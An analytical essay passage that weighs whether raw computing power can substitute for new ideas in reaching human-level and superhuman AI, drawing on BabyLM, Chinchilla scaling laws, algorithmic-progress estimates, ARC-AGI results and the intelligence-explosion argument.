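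Nobody can say with confidence that brains need less computation than machines to become intelligent. Brains may do as much computation with much less energy, a possibility that the popular contrast between an efficient brain and a brute-force computer leaves out. A hundred trillion synapses working in parallel, continuously for decades, do an enormous amount of processing, even if each one handles less than one spike a second.

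Brains and language models also use their computation for different things. A brain uses much of its capacity for seeing, moving and running the body, which a language model doesn't have to do. But no single person knows as many languages or as much medicine and law as a large model does. Nobody can calculate how efficiently either one produces intelligence, because there is no unit for measuring it.

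### How many words does it take to learn a language?

Humans have their clearest advantage in sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A child hears on the order of 100 million words by adolescence. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is over 10 trillion words, or roughly 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

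The difference extends beyond language. Scaruffi cites a study from MIT and Harvard in which people learned Atari video games in a few minutes. A program from the AI company DeepMind needed hundreds of hours of play to reach the same level.

Since 2023, a research competition called BabyLM has tested how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller division. They can use the organisers' collection, which includes recorded conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and a simplified version of Wikipedia, or assemble their own. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, by a participant, entrants could at first use any model and any method of processing the data. In 2025 the organisers limited training to about ten passes through the text.

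One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Other tests measure general knowledge, the ability to track objects as someone moves them between boxes, and performance on language-understanding tasks after extra training.

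*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the small models came close on the grammar test to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. On the language-understanding tasks, they fell short of both Llama and people. Progress had also slowed. In the 100-million-word division, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tests, while the previous year's winning method scored up to 63.0. The earlier method reached 57.3 under the 10-million-word limit, so ten times as much text and a larger network together added less than six points.

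Researchers disagree about what the grammar scores mean. Wilcox (2025) concluded from the first competition that models can learn robust grammar from a human amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, are more sceptical. They find that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally do worse than people on tests of syntax, and they see several ways in which the competition flatters the models:

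- A model that goes through 100 million words ten times has had a billion words of practice, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers answered that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating this as the same thing.
- Much of the text is unlike what small children hear. In the training data of the 2024 winner, only about 10 per cent was speech to children.
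- Choosing the better of two sentences is easier than judging one on its own, which people can do.

These are good reasons not to claim that a model learns grammar as a child does. They matter less to whether machines need trillions of words to learn grammar. Even a billion words, counting every repetition, is less than one ten-thousandth of what Llama 3 was trained on. Most of a large model's training text must be contributing something else, such as facts, skills and familiarity with many subjects.

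Training models the way children learn has helped less than one might expect. The participant writing in The Transmitter thought that borrowing some ideas from how people learn language could improve training. Many teams have tried giving models simple sentences first and harder ones later, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changing the network's design or training objective worked better. The winner in the 10-million-word division, for example, trained its model more on the words it predicted poorly.

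BabyLM also bears on whether computation can make up for a lack of data. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the competition's rules limit words and passes but not FLOP. Models that used more computation did better in the 2024 competition, which is one reason for the later limit on passes. But in 2025 Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and score in the two main divisions.

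All of these models used very little computation, though. A standard rule of thumb for training is six operations per parameter per token. One of the organisers' larger models had about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, so its training took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, a ten-year-old's brain has performed about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 200,000 times as much. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) also says that, on some estimates, the entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child has available. So BabyLM tests models with about as much data as a child gets, but far less computation. Nobody has shown what a machine could learn with as much of both as a child has, and running more passes over the same text may not be a good way to use the extra computation.

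### Do children really learn from less data?

Words are only part of what a child receives. Moravec's figure for the retina, a million detections about ten times a second, gives a rough idea of the rest. If each detection counts as one bit, two eyes send the brain 2 × 10^7 bits a second. A four-year-old who has been awake for eleven hours a day has had about 5.8 × 10^7 seconds of this, or

2 × 10^7 × 5.8 × 10^7 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bits.

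Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate that large language models are trained on 10^14 to 10^15 bits of data. By this measure, a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data as a large language model gets from all its training text, even without counting sound and touch.

Counting raw bits overstates how much more information a child gets from sight than a language model gets from text. What a child sees at one moment is nearly the same as what she saw a tenth of a second earlier, while text repeats itself much less. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak, so sight can't be the main explanation for how people learn language from so few words. Sight better explains how children learn that objects fall or that a cup can hold water.

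Experiments with training models on images as well as text have been discouraging so far. BabyLM had a separate division for such models, since merged into the main divisions, and Choshen and colleagues report that no entry beat the organisers' own models. These results are weak evidence against the value of sensory input, because there was only one entry in 2025 and the competition supplied images in a processed form that may have held the models back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for handling objects.

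### Evolution as a brute-force search

The best answer to the efficiency argument is that evolution produced the brain's efficiency by brute force. A neural network starts training with random connections, whereas a newborn's brain already has specialised regions, many types of cell and rules for changing its connections. These features evolved over hundreds of millions of years, as animals varied at random and natural selection kept the few variations that worked. If we count the resources used to find good connection strengths when training a machine, we should also count the resources evolution used to produce the brain.

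Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated its size in 2020. She multiplied the computation that all nervous systems on Earth perform in an average second by the time since the first ones appeared:

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP.

That is 10^17 times the computation in one human life and 2 × 10^14 times the estimate for training Grok 4. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, it would take about 63 years before Grok 4's training budget could buy that much computation.

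Lloyd and Reilly get an even larger number because they count "bio-ops", which they define as the making or breaking of a chemical bond that does something useful for a living thing. From the energy that life captures from sunlight, they calculate that all living things together perform 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second, or 10^50 to 10^52 over four billion years. Most of this activity keeps cells fed and repaired, so it isn't comparable with FLOP. They also compare this amount of processing with an amount of data, the number of bits in a language model's training text. Cotra's figure is more useful here because it counts only nervous systems.

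Lloyd and Reilly take the size of evolution's search as a reason to doubt that AI will soon match the sophistication of living things. Defenders of brute force can cite the same search as evidence that enough blind search does produce intelligence. Both can be right. Evolution had no theory of intelligence, so its success is the closest thing to a demonstration that enough computation can produce intelligence without one. But if it really takes 10^41 FLOP, evolution's success gives little reason to expect superintelligence by 2045.

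An engineer might need much less computation than that. Natural selection acted only on whether and how well each animal reproduced over its whole life, while training a neural network on text gives a correction for every word. On the other hand, 10^41 may be too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. There is also a selection effect, because people can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. Evolution may have failed on a vast number of other planets, in which case producing intelligence typically takes more computation than the history of this one suggests.

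Counting evolution also changes the comparison for data. A baby's genome is too small to hold anything like a language model's training text, but it can pass on a good way of learning. If training a language model corresponds partly to evolution and partly to childhood, it is unfair to compare all of the training text with the words one child hears. A fairer comparison would also consider how quickly a trained model learns something new.

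Large models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which looks much more like human learning. But a model can need enormous amounts of data to develop this ability. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanism for it develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and they found that BabyLM models don't reliably have it. Learning from a prompt also differs from human learning because it doesn't change the model's connections, and what the model learned is gone in the next conversation unless someone saves it.

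### Does a machine have to be as economical as a brain?

The bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flies more than 11,000 kilometres from Alaska to New Zealand without landing, on a few hundred grams of fat. An airliner burns around a hundred tonnes of fuel over the same distance, but it carries hundreds of people and arrives in half a day. Its designers didn't have to match the bird's energy efficiency to surpass it in speed and carrying capacity.

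The comparison shows that an inefficient machine can still be better than its natural counterpart, but not that every inefficient method eventually works. Airliners depend on a good theory of lift and drag as well as on powerful engines, and more horsepower alone would not have got a plane with badly shaped wings across the Pacific. Kurzweil's own definition of intelligence from 1991, the ability to use limited resources effectively, would also make a wasteful machine less intelligent than an efficient one. But a forecast of superintelligence is about what machines will be able to do, such as curing diseases, even if doing it takes a megawatt of power.

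The brain's efficiency therefore shows that brute force uses a lot of resources and that better methods are possible. It would show that brute force can't work only if the resources needed were more than anyone could supply. The only published calculation that puts the energy requirement that high assumes a simulation of the brain's biology. Recent training runs have probably used more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, though far less than the estimate for evolution.

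Data is the resource most likely to set a hard limit. A company with enough money can build power stations and buy more chips, but it can't buy another 10 trillion words of good human writing if nobody has written them. Lloyd and Reilly note that language models are already running short of digital text, and they expect the problem to be worse for robots and self-driving cars, which have to learn from the physical world. Developers can try to get around the shortage by training models on machine-generated text or on problems whose answers a computer can check. Both approaches replace data with computation, so the less efficiently a learning method uses data, the more its future depends on how well that substitution works.

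## What more computing power has contributed since deep learning

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image recognition competition by a wide margin, after training on two graphics chips designed for video games. Most of the field then switched to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and developers have trained these networks with more computation almost every year since. This period is the best available test of the arguments made by Kurzweil's critics, because researchers have given one broad family of methods about a million times more computing power and measured many of the effects.

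### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a wide margin. He explains that computing power hardly changes during the few years a typical research project lasts, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add what experts know. But computing gets exponentially cheaper, and a few years later a simpler method running on a much bigger computer does better. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computation.

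In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton gives four examples. In chess and Go, programs that searched deeply beat programs built on human strategy. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical programs beat those that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features have replaced programs written to look for edges and simple solid shapes.

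Some of these victories relied more on human knowledge than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue also needed pruning and a scoring formula that people had written. Neural networks for vision have a built-in assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton also chooses fields in which a general method won and leaves out general methods that received more computation but made little progress.

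Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is strong evidence against critics who expected progress to come from writing down how experts think. But Sutton does not claim that computation is enough. He writes that researchers wasted their effort on human knowledge once massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Because somebody had to find that means, the essay supports Kurzweil's weaker claim better than the strong one.

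### A formula for what compute buys

Sutton gives no figure for how much better a system gets with more computation. Researchers have tried to measure this for language models with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The best known comes from the AI company DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results to

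L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because people do not write predictably.
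- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from their training runs. The term A/N^a is the error that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error that comes from limited training text.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND FLOP. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 tokens of text for each parameter therefore needs 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and the formula predicts

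L = 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58.

With 10 billion parameters and the same ratio of text to size, training takes a hundred times as much compute, and the prediction is

L = 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13.

A loss of 2.58 means the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among e^2.58, or about 13, equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.13 is equivalent to a choice among about eight, and a perfect predictor would still have uncertainty equivalent to a choice among about five.

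A hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable part of the loss, everything above 1.69, from 0.89 to 0.44. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, a developer with a fixed budget has to wait almost nine years for each halving. As in chess, exponential growth in hardware produces much slower improvement in results.

The same study also shows how much depends on how developers use the compute. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. With ten times the compute, developers would make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher. Gopher had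 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven percentage points better than Gopher. The two models also differed in a few training details, but most of the gain came from dividing the same compute better between model size and training text.

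### How far can anyone trust the formula?

The exact numbers in the formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. This was partly due to rounding. The DeepMind paper prints b as 0.28, but its source file gives 0.2849, and the difference matters because b is an exponent. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their curve-fitting program had also stopped too early. It produced margins of error so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

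The corrected formula is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. The table compares the corrected and original formulas' predictions for three models, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training compute | Loss, original fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.91 | 1.96 |

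With the correction, returns diminish in much the same way. The correction also strengthens the practical advice, because the corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla, while the original implied about 70. A later check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also found the advice robust. The best ratio of text to model size stays nearly constant because a and b are nearly equal.

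Long-range predictions are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that when researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute, the predictions got worse as the gap grew. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that ordinary choices in fitting the curve can lead to significantly different conclusions. A developer can use such a formula to plan the next model, but it is a poor basis for forecasts to 2045.

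Loss is also different from intelligence, because a model can reduce its loss by learning to spell rare surnames or by learning to follow an argument, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. No value of L corresponds to human-level ability. At the lowest possible loss, a model would predict human writing as well as any model could, but nobody knows what else it could do.

### Where the extra compute came from

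The growth in computing per dollar that Kurzweil charts explains only part of the growth in training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since deep learning began, and puts the increase between 2014 and 2023 at roughly a millionfold. At one doubling every sixteen months, falling prices would have supplied a factor of about 108 over the same period. The remaining factor of nearly 10,000 came from companies spending more money and running more chips for longer.

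The distinction matters for a forecast because budgets can't keep growing this fast for decades. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) forecasts that growth in training compute will slow around 2029, when either investment or chip production reaches its limit. It estimates that AI chips already took up about 15 per cent of the relevant factory capacity in 2025, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before the industry must build more factories. AI progress might slow two or three years later. After that, developers would depend much more on the price trend that Kurzweil has charted. At the recent growth rate of about fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase in compute takes a little over three years, but it would take almost nine from falling prices alone.

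Since 2012, companies have multiplied their spending on computing while it has become steadily cheaper, so these years don't show what cheaper computing alone would do. Kurzweil did expect cheaper computing to attract more investment, but he based his dates on price-performance, and a faster trend that stops around 2029 would not support his forecast for 2045.

### How much came from better methods?

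In 2020 Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran the newest programs for solving a standard kind of logic puzzle on hardware from 1999, and the oldest programs on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of puzzles, so twenty years of better algorithms had improved performance about as much as twenty years of better chips. In other areas of computing, some algorithms have improved much faster than hardware, and many have hardly improved at all.

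Language models are harder to compare this way, because training an old design at modern scale costs a fortune. Ho and colleagues used statistics instead. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and added the date to the scaling law. In their version, a model from year Y behaves as if its size were

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)),

where Y₀ is a reference year and g the yearly rate of improvement, and they treat the training text in the same way. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the gain from better algorithms is equivalent to 22,000 times as much compute.

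The increase in compute was larger still. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor reduced the models' error, averaging over the orders in which the factors could be added. By that measure, 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement came from larger models and more data, and 5 to 40 per cent from better algorithms.

They warn that better algorithms and bigger budgets arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and that they did not directly observe a 22,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for that gain by experiment, removing improvements one at a time from a small modern language model. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the change of basic design described below, together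 reduced it only 7.9-fold at this scale, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates for untested techniques still left the total below 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that become more valuable as models grow. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, compares every part of the text with every other part. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds. To reach a fairly easy target for loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. They extended the two curves to the scale of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and got this breakdown:

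352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's balance of size and text) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total. The estimate is 6.5 times smaller than that of Ho and colleagues. It also depends on a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and someone might find a better way to train large LSTMs, which few people have tried. But in the direct comparison, the gap widened even within the range tested.

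This is about as much support as the strong claim has ever had. If the estimate is right, a developer in 2023 who had never heard of the transformer could have matched one by training an LSTM with 352 times the compute. At the growth rates of the time, larger budgets would have supplied that increase in just over four years, and falling prices in eleven. More computation can substitute for an idea, at least in predicting text. But the extra compute needed grows with the level of performance sought, and the LSTM would also have needed much more text to learn from.

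The gains from better algorithms also depend on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training with 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might be worth only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold hardware gain from Moore's law over the same period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that forecasters are therefore wrong to simply multiply the quality of algorithms by the amount of compute. In the extreme case it considers, a better algorithm improves a system only if there is enough compute to use it. This would also limit what AI systems could gain by inventing algorithms for themselves.

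If the best ideas look unimpressive in small experiments, researchers without large computers may discard them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute would then slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. Rosenblatt's untested idea of adding more layers to the Perceptron is consistent with this. The point helps Kurzweil, who has always needed a reason to expect the software soon after the hardware, and it is a better reason than the resolution of brain scanners.

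However, this evidence does not show that software improves along a smooth curve, because the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. The efficiency of recent transformers appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but the same models show a constant twofold advantage when measured against an ordinary transformer. A chart of algorithmic progress can therefore resemble Kurzweil's charts of computing per dollar even when there have been no new algorithmic ideas for years.

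Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might come from better training data, rather than better algorithms or more compute, and that changing a few assumptions can alter the estimates almost tenfold. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a test of this by Patel and Han in September 2026, which compared two kinds of improvement between 2019 and 2025. They replaced GPT-2's design with that of a recent open model, OLMo-2, and replaced the training text, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked, with a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. Changing the text made more difference. On what they call a naive reading, most of the progress up to 2024 came from better selection of data.

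### A test that extra training did not solve

Since loss is a poor measure of intelligence, testing the critics' claims requires tasks that a model can't have seen in its training text. The AI researcher François Chollet designed such a test in 2019. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how well it performs any particular task.

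Each puzzle in Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, every shape might fall to the bottom, or the largest one might change colour. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles all have different rules, and solving them requires no language and no knowledge beyond simple counting, geometry and the idea of an object.

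Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that scores rose slowly at first. The winner of the 2020 competition solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. Between then and early 2024, developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score by any method rose only to about 34 per cent. If extra training compute were enough to produce general problem-solving, scores should have risen much more.

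The scores then jumped because of a change in method. Until 2024 most models answered immediately, using the connections formed in training. The leading teams in that year's competition let their systems adapt to each puzzle while solving it, either by searching through possible solutions or by training briefly on the puzzle's examples. The best system scored above 50 per cent. Late that year, OpenAI tested a preview of o3, a "reasoning" model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of text before answering. It solved 76 per cent of the puzzles at about $200 per puzzle, and 88 per cent at about $20,000 per puzzle.

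The o3 result supports both sides. Spending $20,000 on computation for one puzzle would have achieved little without the new training method, though the method would have looked less impressive without heavy computation. But spending a hundred times as much added only twelve points, so most of the advance came without the extra computation.

### From 3 per cent to 92.5 per cent

Another flaw of ARC-AGI as a test of intelligence was that a computer could solve many of its puzzles by trying huge numbers of short programs until one fitted. Together, the entries to the 2020 competition solved 49 per cent of the hidden puzzles, mostly in this way. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competitions, released ARC-AGI-2 to make such searches much harder. In the newer puzzles, several rules apply at once, each step depends on the one before, or a symbol in the grid shows which rule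 to use. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle, usually in two or three minutes, although only about three-quarters of attempts succeeded.

In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0 per cent, which Chollet and colleagues regarded as indistinguishable from noise. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the competition's best result, and Longterm Wiki gives two other results from late 2025. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes the model's cost per puzzle as negligible.

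| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium setting) | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | "negligible" |

The competition used a separate hidden set of puzzles, so its score isn't exactly comparable with the others. Even so, the costs show that developers didn't get the higher scores by using more computation per puzzle. Cheaper chips don't explain the improvement either. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every sixteen months, the price of a fixed amount would have fallen by a little more than half between late 2024 and July 2026, so a $20,000 calculation would still have cost nearly $9,000.

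ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a model's scores typically level off as it spends longer on each puzzle. The large gains came from new models and from new ways of using them. Poetiq, for example, built a refinement system around an existing Google model, in which the model proposes a solution, receives criticism and tries again. Developers also did much more reinforcement learning, which takes a great deal of compute. Companies publish too little about their training for anyone to say how much of the gain from 3 to 92.5 per cent came from that compute and how much from better methods.

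Practice may also account for some of it. The foundation publishes a large set of training puzzles, and a developer can generate many more in the same style. Each hidden puzzle is new, but a system that has trained on thousands of grids has had practice that a person seeing one for the first time lacks.

ARC-AGI-3, a new kind of test released in March 2026, gives some idea of how far the skill carried over. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and that GPT-5.6 scored about twenty times as much, still under a tenth of the maximum. In July OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6's score without changing the model, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It enabled two settings that let the model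 keep its earlier reasoning and summarise it when it grew too long, and the model produced less text than before. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all users and were not designed for the test.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard software that connects a model to them, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on levels it completed, Astra often needed fewer actions than the human baseline. Critics who point to machines' poor sample efficiency should take this seriously, because the test measures how much experience a player needs, not how much electricity. However, it measures only experience with the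 game and excludes the vast amount of earlier training.

### When a better model used less compute

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was more capable on most tests than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI concluded that year that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that applying reinforcement learning to a smaller model improved capability more per dollar than another enormous round of training on text.

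The example shows that capability does not simply follow the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times the compute in the original training would have, though reasoning models need more computation for each answer. But a new method often uses little compute at first because nobody has scaled it up yet. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had expanded its reinforcement learning, and thought that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

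### Researchers' doubts about more scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is good evidence that few AI researchers held the strong claim. It is less informative about Kurzweil's weaker claim, because a respondent could expect AGI by 2029 from approaches that were not yet current. The survey also came before nearly all the progress on ARC-AGI-2, and it is unclear whether reasoning models would have counted as a current approach or a new one.

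Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling carry weight because he helped to create AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and did as much as anyone to promote scaling. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divided recent AI history into an age of research, up to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He accepted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but doubted that it would transform everything. He also said that models still generalise much worse than people. Sutskever now runs a company with far less computing power than its largest rivals, so he has an interest in research mattering more than scale. The scaling law supports him on one point, since a hundredfold increase only halves the avoidable error.

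Yann LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on deep learning, still does not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence, the French magazine *Alliancy* reported in September 2026. He thinks a machine has to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and use that knowledge to predict the effects of its actions. He left Meta to found a company that builds such systems. They are also neural networks and need plenty of computation, so LeCun's disagreement with advocates of scaling is mainly about which systems to scale.

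In its case for scaling, Patel's *Will scaling work* answers the objection that developers will run out of text. It argues that models can produce their own training data by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, if they are better at judging an argument than at coming up with one. Patel reports that nearly all the researchers he talks to at the big AI companies are confident of making this work, though they won't tell him how. "There's so much low hanging fruit in terms of what we can try here," they say. Later progress in reinforcement learning supports some of their confidence. But their argument also predicts that researchers will find new methods, so it supports the weaker claim. The ARC Prize Foundation drew the opposite conclusion from its 2025 results, writing "New ideas still needed" on its website, though the two sides disagreed less than their slogans suggest.

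### Which predictions failed?

Several critics were wrong about what larger learning systems would do. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models answered such questions correctly within about a year. Etzioni's remark that computers only retrieve words does not fit a system that solves puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Understanding AI predicted that models would level off around human ability on many tasks because they would have nothing more to learn from books. That also looks doubtful. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. If so, it produced solutions that it could not have learned from books.

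Chollet's objection has held up better. He argued that larger language models alone would not solve his puzzles, and language models did not solve them until developers changed how models learn and how they use computation while answering. Deutsch's view that a machine needs a philosophical theory of explanation before it can have general intelligence is harder to defend than it was in 2012. Nobody has refuted it, though, because he can still deny that any existing system has general intelligence.

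The evidence from these years weighs against the strong claim. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same compute, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less, and a 10,000-fold increase in training compute did little to raise ARC-AGI scores until the method changed. Each of these improvements depended on new ideas from researchers.

Researchers did not need many new ideas, at least by the standards of critics who expected to wait for a theory of the mind. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured gain in efficiency up to 2023 to two changes, one of which was a better rule for dividing a computing budget. The ideas were general, and researchers found them within a few years of having computers large enough to show their value. Each idea also helped more on the next generation of machines. Kurzweil's weaker claim predicts this pattern. The claim holds for the period in which compute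 grew fourfold a year, but nobody has yet seen how quickly new ideas arrive when compute grows at the pace of his chart.

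## Whether human-level machines would soon become superintelligent

Kurzweil expects machines to far surpass people soon after matching them, because hardware will keep improving and the machines will redesign themselves. Better hardware would matter even without self-improvement. If a computer matches a person in 2029 and computing per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, the same money will buy about 180 times as much computation ten years later, enough to run about 180 copies of the machine. But 180 ordinary programmers may never do what one outstanding mathematician does, so the forecast of superintelligence depends heavily on self-improvement.

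The statistician I. J. Good made the argument for self-improvement in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers restated it in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that is better than people at every intellectual activity can design a better machine than people can. Since people designed the first such machine, it can design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

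### The speed explosion

Chalmers notes that people sometimes combine this with a "speed explosion", in which the machines become faster rather than cleverer. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, credits the idea to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the following two years' work in six months. The total time is

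T = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years.

Halving every term gives T/2 = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is the same series without its first term. So T/2 = T − 2, and T = 4. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the first such researchers started work in 2029, computers would become infinitely fast in 2033. At the end of each doubling, t years after the start, the speed is

speed(t) = 4 / (4 − t)

times what it was at the beginning. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Exponential growth never does.

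Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent infinite speed, but he points out that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the world could change enormously before computers reach them. Manufacturing would become a problem much sooner, because the tenth doubling would have to take 34 hours, including the time to make the new chips.

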